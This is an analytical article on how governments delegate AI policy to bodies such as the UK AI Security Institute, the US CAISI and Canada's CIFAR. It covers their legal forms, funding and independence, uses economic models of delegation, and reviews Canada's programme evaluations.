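# Delegating national AI policy to independent research bodies

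## The institutes and what governments have asked of them

National AI policy covers the choices a government makes about artificial intelligence, such as which research to pay for, which dangers to investigate and what to ask of the companies that build the systems. Ministries do much of this work themselves, but since the mid-2010s several governments have delegated parts of it to research bodies, a loose term for the institutes, charities, agencies and specialised government units that work mainly through research. When a government delegates a task, it defines the task and the body uses its own judgement in carrying it out. The task can be to run a funding programme, advise, test a company's model, draft a technical standard or, more rarely, make a decision that binds others.

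The most prominent of these bodies are now the AI safety institutes, some of which have since dropped "safety" from their names. They are state-backed technical bodies that study and test advanced AI for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and their main tool is evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Governments were delegating AI policy years before these institutes existed, but at that time they mostly delegated control of research money.

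### From research money to model testing

The British government and five universities set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science. Its remit expanded to include artificial intelligence two years later. The Turing is a registered charity, and ministers wanted it to produce good science, trained people and some benefit to industry and the state, roughly what they want from any national research centre. Its job did not include checking whether a particular company's product was safe to release.

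In 2017 Canada's federal government asked the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto charity founded in 1982, to run its C$125 million Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, often described as the world's first national AI strategy. This went much further than giving the charity a grant, because CIFAR was now administering a national programme. It passed most of the work on to three regional institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto) and set up research chairs to keep scientists in the country.

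The turn towards safety came in Britain in 2023. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan trace the institute model to a taskforce the British government set up that April on foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products run. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise that the government could examine their frontier models before release. In November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, or AISI.

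The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024, according to Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network for AI safety. Countries could join without having an institute. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, France, Italy, Germany and Australia were members but had not yet announced a dedicated body.

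This makes the institutes hard to count. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides Britain with organisations like AISI. They link the figure to the announcement of the network, so they are probably counting its members. A second wave of institutes did follow, however. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre in May 2024. Canada and South Korea launched institutes that November, France and India announced theirs in January 2025, a Chinese association presented itself in Paris in February 2025, and Australia announced an institute in November 2025.

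The institutes' names and hosts have kept changing. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The older abbreviation is still more convenient because almost everything written about the centre before that autumn uses it.

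### Legal forms

A body's legal form determines, among other things, who employs its staff, who is responsible for its money and who can close it down. Governments have used six legal forms for AI research bodies, and some institutes combine them.

A **unit inside a ministry** has no legal existence of its own. The ministry employs its staff and holds its budget. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is such a unit, and describes itself on its home page as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In Britain, authority over such a unit runs down from the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, through directors general and directors. DSIT's *Accounting officer system statement 2026* sets out this chain and explains who answers to Parliament for which public money (DSIT, 2026).

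That department no longer exists. Andy Burnham abolished it on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, when it was barely three and a half years old. Kattel (2026), in *The Moving Ministry*, uses the case to show how easily a British prime minister can move, rename or close a department, whereas governments on the European continent would have to make legal changes that might take years. AISI's new host is the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026). When de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors at the end of November, the footer of the page on the institute's website still named the old department as host. The fact sheet is the more reliable source, and later announcements are consistent with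 it, including the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published in September.

A **public agency** has its own management and usually its own accounts. Britain has two main versions. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, runs its own operations under a chief executive who answers to Parliament for its spending. A non-departmental public body, such as UK Research and Innovation, Britain's largest public funder of research, is more independent. It receives a grant from the department, and its own board oversees the work. DSIT explained that acts of Parliament created some of its public bodies, often with provisions on how free from government they should be, while others are "simply administrative forms of separation" from the department. The UK Space Agency was an executive agency until 31 March 2026 and became part of the department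 the next day. A body whose existence and powers are set out in an act is harder to absorb, because ministers cannot abolish it on their own authority.

Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Under Japanese law, IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a legal person separate from the economy ministry, which sets its goals.

South Korea placed its AI safety institute within a **state research institute**, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI is a large public laboratory with its own researchers and legal personality, funded mainly by the government. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for a safety institute by name, which gives the Korean body a basis in statute that AISI lacks.

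Singapore's national AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre opened in 2022 to work on technologies such as privacy-preserving data sharing, and the government designated it as the institute two years later. Its researchers work for the university, and the government influences them through its funding and the role it has given the centre.

CIFAR and the Turing are both **charities**, which are private bodies with public purposes. Their boards have a legal duty to those purposes, and the government deals with them as a funder, through grant agreements whose conditions can be strict or loose. The 2025 dispute over the Turing's direction was about how far a minister may pressure such a board.

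The remaining form is a **network of existing bodies**. France's INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, links four organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state unit that analyses digital platforms. The government created no new legal entity for it. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer the group jointly. India has a hub-and-spoke version, in which a small centre under the electronics ministry assigns projects to universities and other partners. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together universities, state think tanks and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in exchanges with foreign institutes.

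The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of the federal industry ministry, but CIFAR runs one stream of its research and the National Research Council, a federal agency, runs the other. It therefore does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

### The bodies side by side

The British and American entries below are current as of late 2026, except for the Turing's funding. The entries for other countries describe each arrangement as its government announced it, and the years show how old the information is.

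| Body | Host | Legal form | Delegated task | Funding | Legal powers over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR (Canada) | None | Charity | Running the national AI research strategy; part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research | C$125 million for the strategy (2017); C$443.8 million for its second phase, shared with other bodies (2021) | None |
| Alan Turing Institute (UK) | None | Charity | National research in data science and AI | £100 million over five years from a research council (2024), plus other grants and contracts | None |
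| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | Unit inside a ministry | Testing frontier models, informing policymakers, safety research and grants | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | None |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Unit inside a public agency | Testing by agreement, guidance on evaluation, contact with industry | $10 million a year | None of its own |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry (ISED) | Unit inside a ministry, with research at CIFAR and the National Research Council | Research on the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million over five years (2024) | None |
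| Japan AI Safety Institute | IPA | Unit inside a public agency | Evaluation methods, guidance, coordination among ministries | Through IPA (2024) | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | ETRI | Part of a state research institute | Evaluation, research, policy support | Through ETRI and the science ministry (2024) | None; the ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | University centre | Research on testing, safe design and deployment | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre (2022) | None |
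| INESIA (France) | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Network of existing bodies | Joint evaluation and research | Through its members (2025) | None of its own; members keep theirs |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Network around a small hub | Safety research and tools suited to Indian languages and conditions | Through the Mission (2025) | None |
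| China AI Safety and Development Association | None; members are mostly state-linked | Network of existing bodies | Research exchange, representation abroad | No public figure (2025) | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Unit inside a ministry | Testing, monitoring of risks, advice to regulators | A$29.9 million (2025) | None |

The funding figures are not all directly comparable. AISI's come from the research spending plans that DSIT drew up before its abolition, which give £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Those two are fairly comparable, since both pay chiefly for a staff of specialists, though AISI also lists more than £15 million in grants among its activities. CIFAR's hundreds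 of millions are harder to compare because it passes much of that money on to others. INESIA may appear to cost nothing simply because its costs are in its members' budgets.

The institutes' tasks have also shifted. AISI's core work is testing models before their release. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 (DSIT, 2026), the institute had tested more than thirty of the most advanced models and had over a hundred technical staff. In October 2026 the minister for AI promised AISI a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards, as part of Britain's preparation for its G20 presidency (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Standards were part of the American centre's work from the start, because NIST is a standards agency. The centre is consulting until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra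 help a model gives to a person attempting something, including something harmful. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research.

The last column is nearly empty. In AISI's case, this means the institute relies on voluntary access, examining a model only by agreement with the developer, who may withdraw permission. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that Parliament had passed no law on frontier AI by early 2026, and in November Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation would change this. In his October speech, Narayan described the factory inspectorate of 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills, as a modest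 start to a deeply important principle. Those inspectors could enter a mill and enforce the law there, whereas AISI's testers need the developer's permission to examine a model.

CAISI likewise depends on agreements with developers. In 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It still had no statute of its own that June, when the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself let it demand a model from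 anyone.

### What the first institutes had in common

In October 2024, when most of the bodies in the table were new or did not yet exist, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a survey that later overviews have relied on. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, identifies the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and compares them with similar bodies in the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore. All three first-wave institutes were technical institutions within government, and none had regulatory powers. Each had a mandate, an official statement of purpose, limited to the safety of advanced AI.

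In theory, these traits supported one another. In Iyer's summary of the argument, government status gave the institutes authority and resources, helped them gain access to models and gave them more leverage with unwilling companies. Because they had little regulatory authority, they also avoided some of the usual bureaucracy and could concentrate on testing and good practice. IAPS grouped their work into research, standards and cooperation, all centred on evaluation. The survey also records that critics were already complaining that the institutes were too narrow, that they duplicated existing standards bodies, and that their closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

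The survey covered only three institutes, each less than a year old, and described its account of them as a simplified snapshot. It is still a useful baseline for seeing where later bodies differ.

Australia's institute hardly departs from the model. Korea's is technical and public, but it works from a laboratory outside the ministry and has a place in statute. The Indian and French arrangements have a governmental centre, but most of the expertise is in partner organisations that also do other work. China's association is further from the model, since it is a group of institutions not formally housed in any ministry. Canada's institute relies on a charity for part of its research. Singapore was already an exception in 2024, because its institute is governmental by designation and funding but its staff work for a university.

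The institutes' mandates have also become more varied. Iyer expected that a second wave of institutes, especially in developing countries, might pursue innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety, and the Chinese association has "development" in its name. In the first wave, the American centre's task now includes "harnessing" commercial systems as well as securing them, in NIST's wording, and AISI has narrowed its focus to risks that bear on security.

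The national institutes still have no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office has been an exception from the start. It houses a safety unit that does work like AISI's, but it is also a regulator. *AI Safety Institutes* explains that the office can request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the AI Act. Iyer reports that IAPS left it out of the first wave because its mandate was so much broader and stronger.

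By November 2026 some analysts had stopped requiring countries to have an institute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which scores and compares countries, gives credit for a national AI safety research institution, a laboratory or just a dedicated research programme. A country could therefore qualify by funding a programme through a research council, without testing any models.

### The word "independent"

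*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), a proposal for a continental institute in Africa, divides existing safety institutes into those inside government departments and those "independent from government". This is a sensible first distinction, but some institutes inside government departments are also called independent.

The Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The same report cites two former officials as saying that CAISI's officials answer informally to a White House office, so "independent" can hardly mean more than separate from the department's other divisions. In India, the ministry's AI programme, which houses the safety institute, is formally an "Independent Business Division" of a state-owned company. Kore and Dhawan call the safety institutes independent from direct regulatory power, meaning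 that the institutes have no such power. They also write that AISI keeps its independence as an evaluator, partly by withholding details of its methods so that nobody can game the tests. This is independence from the companies, which even a unit under a minister's direct control could have.

British officials use "independent" more precisely and distinguish several degrees of it. DSIT calls an executive agency "operationally independent", meaning that its chief executive runs the operation and the budget. A non-departmental public body has an independent board. In July 2026, DSIT listed two parts of the department itself as functionally independent: the Government Office for Science and a committee that advises on regulatory reform. AISI was not on the list. CIFAR and the Turing are charities with their own boards and no minister above them in law, so they would count as independent under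 almost any definition based on legal form, but both depend on the state for much of their money.

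## Delegation: handing over money, advice, testing or decisions

A body's legal form shows how independent it is of ministers, but not how much responsibility they have given it. Although CIFAR is legally more independent than AISI, its main job for the government is to distribute research money, whereas AISI's staff judge how dangerous the world's most capable models are.

"Delegation" can mean giving a body any task that it carries out using its own judgement, but political scientists often use the word more narrowly. In *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (2002), Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet reserve it for a formal legal act that moves policymaking authority from elected politicians to an institution that voters do not elect and politicians do not directly manage. Central banks and competition authorities fit that definition. Hardly any of the AI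 institutes do, because governments have given them work but very little authority over anyone else. The wider definition suits AI policy better, as long as one keeps track of what governments have actually handed over.

### How much judgement passes to the body

The tasks in this table run roughly from the least judgement to the most.

| Task | What the government settles | What the body settles | Example |
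|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a budget | The purpose, the total and the eligible costs | Who gets the money | CIFAR's research chairs |
| Advising | The question | The answer, which ministers may ignore | AISI's work for policymakers |
| Testing | The kinds of risk that matter | The methods, and what counts as a worrying result | AISI's and CAISI's evaluations |
| Setting standards | The subject and the procedure | The rule that others should follow | NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift |
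| Deciding | The aims and the legal powers | The outcome of each case | The EU's AI Office |

A government can attach tight conditions to a grant and check afterwards where the money went. It can also ignore advice. Test results are harder to set aside, because officials who need outside testers cannot check the results themselves. The minister's later decision therefore depends on what the testers chose to measure. A body that sets standards tells other people how to behave. Many standards are voluntary at first and become binding when a law or a large buyer requires them. A body with the power to decide can settle individual cases without anyone else's agreement.

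This order has exceptions, because the terms of the arrangement matter at least as much as the type of task. A charity that may fund any scientist it likes for ten years, for example, has more discretion than a laboratory that runs one fixed test on whatever it is sent.

Delegation differs from contracting out, in which the government specifies a product and pays a supplier to deliver it. A firm contracted to build a computing cluster chooses its own methods but has no say in what the cluster is for. A research body with a delegated task also decides part of the purpose, such as which researchers deserve support or which dangers to look for. Both arrangements can be set up by contract, so it is not always possible to tell them apart from the paperwork.

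The government delegates even less when it consults. It asks people for their views, has no obligation to them and writes the policy itself. Members of an advisory body answer a defined question and put their names to the answer, whereas someone who fills in an online survey has no task and no responsibility for the result.

### Why ministers delegate

Thatcher and Stone Sweet list several reasons why politicians delegate power. Three apply easily to AI: the independent body knows more than the ministry, its commitments can outlast an election, and it can take the blame.

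The most familiar argument for delegation is that it brings in expertise. Few civil servants can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or which of two young machine-learning researchers will do better work, but a specialised body can recruit people who can. The main objection is that specialists have their own preferences. Researchers tend to want more money for research, and safety testers may worry about safety more than the public does. A minister who lacks the knowledge to do the work will usually also fail to notice when those preferences have shaped the result. Governments can also sometimes get expertise without an independent body, by employing specialists directly. AISI's specialists, for example, work inside a ministry.

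Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote mainly about European regulation, put more weight on commitment. A politician who promises a policy today may want to break the promise later, when an election is near or they want to spend the money on something else. People who expect this will not rely on the promise. For example, a researcher deciding whether to move to Edmonton for five years has to judge whether the promise will last. The promise is easier to believe if a body the minister doesn't control is in charge of the policy.

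In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Majone separates delegating for credibility from delegating to save effort or obtain expertise. A minister seeking expertise should choose a body that shares the ministry's aims, while one seeking credibility needs a body that will carry on after those aims have changed. The minister may even prefer a body whose aims already differ from the ministry's, as when a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

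The objection to commitment is that elections are supposed to change policy. An arrangement that survives a change of government also preserves the old government's mistakes, a serious drawback in a field where the facts can change within a year. The commitment also depends on its legal basis. A ministry unit such as AISI, whose parent department has already disappeared once, cannot guarantee much on its own.

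Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) covers the least flattering reason for delegating, which is to avoid blame. Hood describes how politicians and officials arrange formal responsibilities so that others will take the blame for failures. An expert body is useful for this because a minister can say that the scientists made the choice. One objection is that this helps the minister but not the public, who may find that nobody answers for a bad decision. It may not even help the minister, since voters often blame the government for a visible disaster, whoever was formally responsible. Still, the practice has an advantage, because a body that takes the blame can also deliver unwelcome news that a minister would have put off, such as that a popular product is dangerous.

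### A model of the choice

Economists have a standard way to weigh the body's knowledge against its preferences. Suppose a policy is a number, such as the strictness of a safety rule, and the right number depends on a fact x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −R and R. A policy p then causes a loss of (p − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

A minister who cannot see x does best to choose the midpoint, 0. The loss is then x², which averages R²/3 over the range. An expert body can see x, but it prefers a policy that is off by a fixed amount b, so it chooses x + b and the loss is always b². Delegation therefore gives the lower average loss when b² < R²/3, or |b| < R/√3, which is about 0.58R.

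With R = 3 and b = 1, the average loss is 3 if the minister decides and 1 if the body does. The minister should keep the decision only if the body's bias is larger than about 1.73. The model implies that the less the minister knows, the more bias is worth accepting. It also implies that, among equally expert bodies, the minister should choose the one whose preferences are closest to the minister's own, which political scientists call the ally principle.

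In practice the minister knows something and the experts make mistakes. Let v be the average squared error of the minister's best guess about x, and s the average squared error of the body's. Delegation then lowers the expected loss when b² + s < v, that is, when the body's advantage in knowledge, v − s, exceeds b². Uncertainty that everyone shares raises s and v together, so it gives no reason to delegate, though people often argue for expert bodies by pointing out how uncertain AI is. If nobody can yet tell whether a test predicts real harm, the testers will do no better than the minister, and their bias makes the expected loss larger.

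### Taking advice instead

The basic model compares only two options, but a minister could also keep the decision and ask the body what it knows. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert can convey by words alone when the expert's preferences differ from the decision-maker's.

In the example, the body wants a policy 1 higher than the minister does. If the minister trusted exact reports, the body would exaggerate them. The minister knows this, so exact reports are not credible. The body can credibly give a coarser report that x is either below or above −2. The minister responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is −2.5 for the lower range and 0.5 for the upper. When x is exactly −2, the body would like a policy of −1, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting on either side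 of −2. The average loss is 1.75.

| Arrangement (R = 3, b = 1) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Minister decides alone | 3 |
| Minister decides after hearing the body's advice | 1.75 |
| Body decides freely | 1 |
| Body decides, but may not go above 2 | 0.78 |

Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that this ranking holds beyond this example. When x is evenly spread, full delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information, which requires |b| < R/2. The minister loses more from what the body holds back when advising than from its bias when deciding. If the bias is between R/2 and R/√3 (here, 1.5 and 1.73), advice is worthless, but delegation is still better than an uninformed decision.

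In the last row of the table, the minister lets the body choose freely within limits, an arrangement of the kind Bengt Holmström analysed in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). With a ceiling of 2, the body makes its preferred choice when x is below 1 and otherwise chooses the ceiling. The limit prevents the most excessive choices, but decisions still draw on most of what the body knows. Governments do something similar when they write conditions into funding agreements.

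None of this proves that AI institutes should have the power to decide. Dessein's result assumes that the minister cannot check anything the body reports and cannot step back in after delegating. Real ministers can ask for the methods, get a second opinion or compare earlier warnings with what later happened, which makes advice more valuable than it is in the model. Most of the AI institutes are in the advice row anyway, since they test and report and somebody else decides.

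The model also assumes that b is known and fixed, although a body's preferences can drift and a minister may misjudge them from the start. It assumes that the body learns x without effort or expense, and that the minister's aims are the same as the public's. It treats a policy that is too lax as exactly as bad as one that is too strict, which few people who worry about catastrophic risks would accept. It leaves out commitment and blame. The model is therefore a fair test of the argument from knowledge but is little help in judging the other two.

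### What Canada gave to CIFAR

The common description of Canada as having delegated its national AI strategy to CIFAR is more accurate for some periods than others, and official accounts of 2017 differ. In the web edition of its first programme review, the federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2022), wrote that the government had selected CIFAR "to develop and lead" the strategy, but in the PDF edition it wrote "to administer funding" instead. Mark Schaan, a senior federal official, told a parliamentary committee that CIFAR "helped develop" the strategy, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

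In its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), ISED describes itself as the lead department for the "development, oversight, and coordination" of the strategy's second phase. CIFAR administers the talent and research part.

The money tells a similar story. In 2017 ISED gave CIFAR the whole C$125 million of the first phase. The second phase has C$443.8 million for the ten years from 2021, of which CIFAR receives C$208 million. The rest goes to other organisations:

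- C$125 million to the Global Innovation Clusters, groups that pay for commercial projects in particular industries
- C$60 million directly to the three regional institutes, for work with businesses
- C$40 million for computing capacity
- C$8.6 million for technical standards

Even the C$208 million overstates CIFAR's role in AI. ISED's earlier review shows that C$48 million of it renews CIFAR's general research programmes, which cover subjects such as quantum materials and child development. That leaves about C$160 million for the AI strategy, or 36 percent of the second phase's funding, whereas CIFAR previously held all of the strategy's money.

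CIFAR has real discretion over that part but shares it with the institutes. ISED sets the terms in a contribution agreement, a contract that attaches conditions to public money. The institutes nominate researchers for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which provide five years of funding, and CIFAR approves the nominees. CIFAR's own agreements with the institutes restrict the money to graduate students, a supplement to the chairholder's salary, administration and small equipment. In the first phase, CIFAR passed 93 percent of the funds to the institutes and kept 7 percent for administration, coordination and a programme on AI's effects on society.

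Canada has delegated spending to CIFAR, which also provides some advice. Chairholders took part in 118 international policy consultations between 2017–18 and 2020–21, against a target of five, and CIFAR helped the government's advisory council on AI consult the public. But CIFAR does not decide Canada's AI policy. The arrangement fits the model fairly well. The government relied on CIFAR to pick researchers, a task specialists know far more about than officials, and used other channels for commercialisation, where academics' preferences probably differ more from its own.

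### What the programme reviews found

ISED's audit and evaluation branch carried out both reviews, as federal law requires, so the ministry was judging a programme it had designed and paid for.

The 2022 review covers April 2016 to March 2021. The evaluators read documents and performance data, held 31 interviews, wrote five case studies and surveyed people whom CIFAR had supported. The survey received 219 replies, a response rate of 30 percent, with about 50 from AI chairs. The results were favourable. CIFAR had 105 active chairs by March 2021, against a target of 85, and had recruited slightly more than half of them and retained the rest. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers under the institutes' members rose from 504 to 1,431 in three years. Most interviewees considered the model efficient, and none proposed a different one.

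That last finding is weaker than it sounds. ISED's evaluators acknowledged that many interviewees had helped deliver the programme or benefited from it, so their answers may have been too positive. They also found double-counting and implausibly high values in the publication figures that members of CIFAR's general programmes reported for themselves.

The later review covers November 2020 to March 2025 and leaves out the work on standards. Its cover date of January 2025 cannot be right, because the review includes figures for the whole of 2024–25, which ended in March 2025, and ISED lists it under 2025–26. The intended date was probably January 2026.

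The evaluators surveyed the chairs again, and 72 of the 120 replied, a much better response rate of 60 percent. They also held 38 interviews, six with ISED managers and 32 with leaders of the funded organisations, chairholders and members of the programme's committees, so nearly everyone they consulted had a connection to the strategy.

There were 129 chairs in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 for March 2026. Chairholders supervised 310 students who graduated that year, almost twice the target. In the survey, 42 percent of chairs said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, and most of the others said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. About 61 percent had considered a job abroad.

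These answers are good evidence that the money mattered but poor evidence for delegation, because surveys of grant holders cannot show what a ministry would have achieved with the same budget. A professor who could not have hired students without a grant would presumably say so whether the grant came from a ministry or an independent body.

The 2022 survey comes closest to comparing CIFAR's funding with direct federal funding. Fifty-eight researchers in CIFAR's general programmes who had received both made the comparison, and 47 rated CIFAR's process as very efficient in the flexibility it allowed them. That flexibility is a real advantage for researchers, but the respondents were not the AI chairs, and the question was about convenience rather than results.

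The Canada Excellence Research Chairs may have offered a better comparison. Canada's federal research councils run this scheme to attract leading scientists, with awards of C$10 million over seven years. The 2022 review mentions it as a complement to CIFAR's work, but nobody seems to have used it to test whether CIFAR recruits better people, recruits them faster or keeps them longer than the government's own agencies do.

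Canada's international standing meanwhile declined. ISED's later review cites rankings by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, of where the top 0.5 percent of AI researchers work. Canada fell from second in 2019, with 10 percent of them, to sixth in 2022, with 3 percent. The evaluators explain that Canada's research workforce kept growing but other countries' grew faster. It would be unfair to blame CIFAR alone, since a hundred or so chairs cannot outweigh the spending of the United States and China, and Canada might have fallen further without them. Still, the number of chairs rose by about half over the same period, so CIFAR was doing what it had agreed to do while Canada lost ground on what the chairs were meant to secure.

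The evaluators' main criticism was of weak central coordination. Coordination between the strategy's parts was mostly informal, interviewees saw a risk of duplicated work, and some people wrongly thought that CIFAR, whose mandate covers only research and talent, was supposed to coordinate the whole field. Interviewees wanted ISED to do more, and the evaluation's first recommendation was that it should. ISED had kept coordination for itself, so this finding is weak evidence against delegation. If anything, it suggests that splitting a programme among many bodies creates central work that ISED had not done well enough.

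International discussion of responsible AI grew quickly after 2021, and CIFAR's staff and others told the evaluators that taking part had become essential. The government had not fully anticipated this work or paid for it in the second phase, so CIFAR and its partner institutions covered the cost from their own budgets. About 30 percent of CIFAR's funding came from non-federal sources, which let it respond to a need the government had missed. It had to rely on this money because the terms of its federal funding reflected what the ministry had thought important in 2021. The evaluators recommended that ISED look at ways to fund the work specifically.

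### Who wrote the 2026 strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. This time there is little doubt that the ministry, ISED, wrote it. The federal catalogue lists ISED as the issuing body of *Canada's national artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), and the text opens with a message from the minister.

ISED ran a 30-day consultation in October 2025, before the strategy was drafted, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from National AI Strategy consultation* (2026). In his message, published by ISED, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, refers to more than 11,000 submissions and the views of a 28-member expert task force. Solomon and his team also spoke to university leaders during the drafting, including Robert Asselin, the head of an association of research universities, according to University Affairs' *New federal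 AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*.

Asking 11,000 people for their views is consultation, not delegation, and the task force at most gave advice. But a ministry that keeps the drafting to itself can still listen to too narrow a range of people. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, describes an open letter whose signatories objected that the task force had no human rights experts or members from civil society groups, and that the online survey favoured particular answers. They boycotted the process and set up their own "People's Consultation on AI". Scassa thought the ministry should have learned from similar criticism of its failed AI bill.

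In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes asked the government for another C$186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*. They warned that Canada would soon have no way to recruit more AI researchers. The government did not immediately agree. On 21 May 2026, two weeks before the launch of the new strategy, CIFAR committed the last C$24 million of the C$162.2 million it was administering, which brought the number of chairs to 143.

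The new strategy leaves CIFAR in charge of the chairs and promises to expand them to nearly 200. ISED's starting figure of 130 apparently predates the May awards. CIFAR also keeps its research stream for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Most of the new money goes elsewhere. The institutes are to receive C$130 million for commercialisation, and a fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing gets C$700 million, more than four times what CIFAR had for the chairs and related work over a decade. In its *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), CIFAR welcomed the plan and called itself a "core partner" of the strategy since 2017. That description is fair, since CIFAR runs an important part of the policy but does not write it.

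The chairs also offer some evidence on Majone's argument about commitment. The programme began under Justin Trudeau, gained a ten-year budget in 2021 and continued under Carney. The AI bill that the ministry had sponsored died during the same transition, when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, as Baker McKenzie notes. This was an easy test, however, because the Liberal Party stayed in power throughout, and a funding agreement does not need Parliament's approval in the way that a bill does. Such agreements can also be cancelled. According to ISED's 2022 review, CIFAR lost a good part of its provincial income when a five-year provincial agreement was cancelled.

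The length of the commitment now depends on the government again. Elissa Strome, the CIFAR executive who runs the programme, told Hemmadi that all existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027 and that there would be no gap if an extension came within the financial year. The strategy, which came out two weeks later, sets a target for the number of chairs but no budget for reaching it.

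## Independence from ministers

CIFAR can choose researchers without asking a minister, but it cannot make the government renew their funding. Its freedom on paper is therefore a poor guide to how it would act if a minister threatened to end that funding. Political scientists deal with this problem by distinguishing formal independence from ministers, which a body gets from its legal form, appointment rules and funding terms, from actual independence, which it shows when its judgement and its funder's wishes differ.

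It is hard to tell whether a research body is actually independent while it agrees with its funder, because it would act the same way if it were obeying. An open disagreement is more informative. Britain had one in 2025, when a cabinet minister told the Alan Turing Institute to change direction.

### Measuring independence

The best-known measure of formal independence is an index that the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi published in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), adapting earlier work on central banks. Gilardi designed it for regulators, such as telecoms and financial authorities. A researcher reads the law that set up an agency and answers 21 questions in five groups:

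- the status of the agency's head
- the status of its board
- its relations with government and parliament
- its control over its money and organisation
- its regulatory powers

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. For example, an agency scores 0 on one question if a single minister appoints its head and 1 if its own board does. The index is the average of the five group averages.

Suppose a charity scores 1 in each of the first three groups, 0.5 for money because the state provides part of its income, and 0 for powers because it can only give advice. Its index is 3.5 divided by 5, or 0.7. Using the index for research bodies has two problems. An advisory body cannot score above 0.8, even if ministers have no control over it, because Gilardi counts regulatory power as part of independence. Averaging also means that a high score in one group offsets a low score in another. But a funder who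 controls the money may be able to use it to change the head and the agenda too, so the lowest score can matter more than the average.

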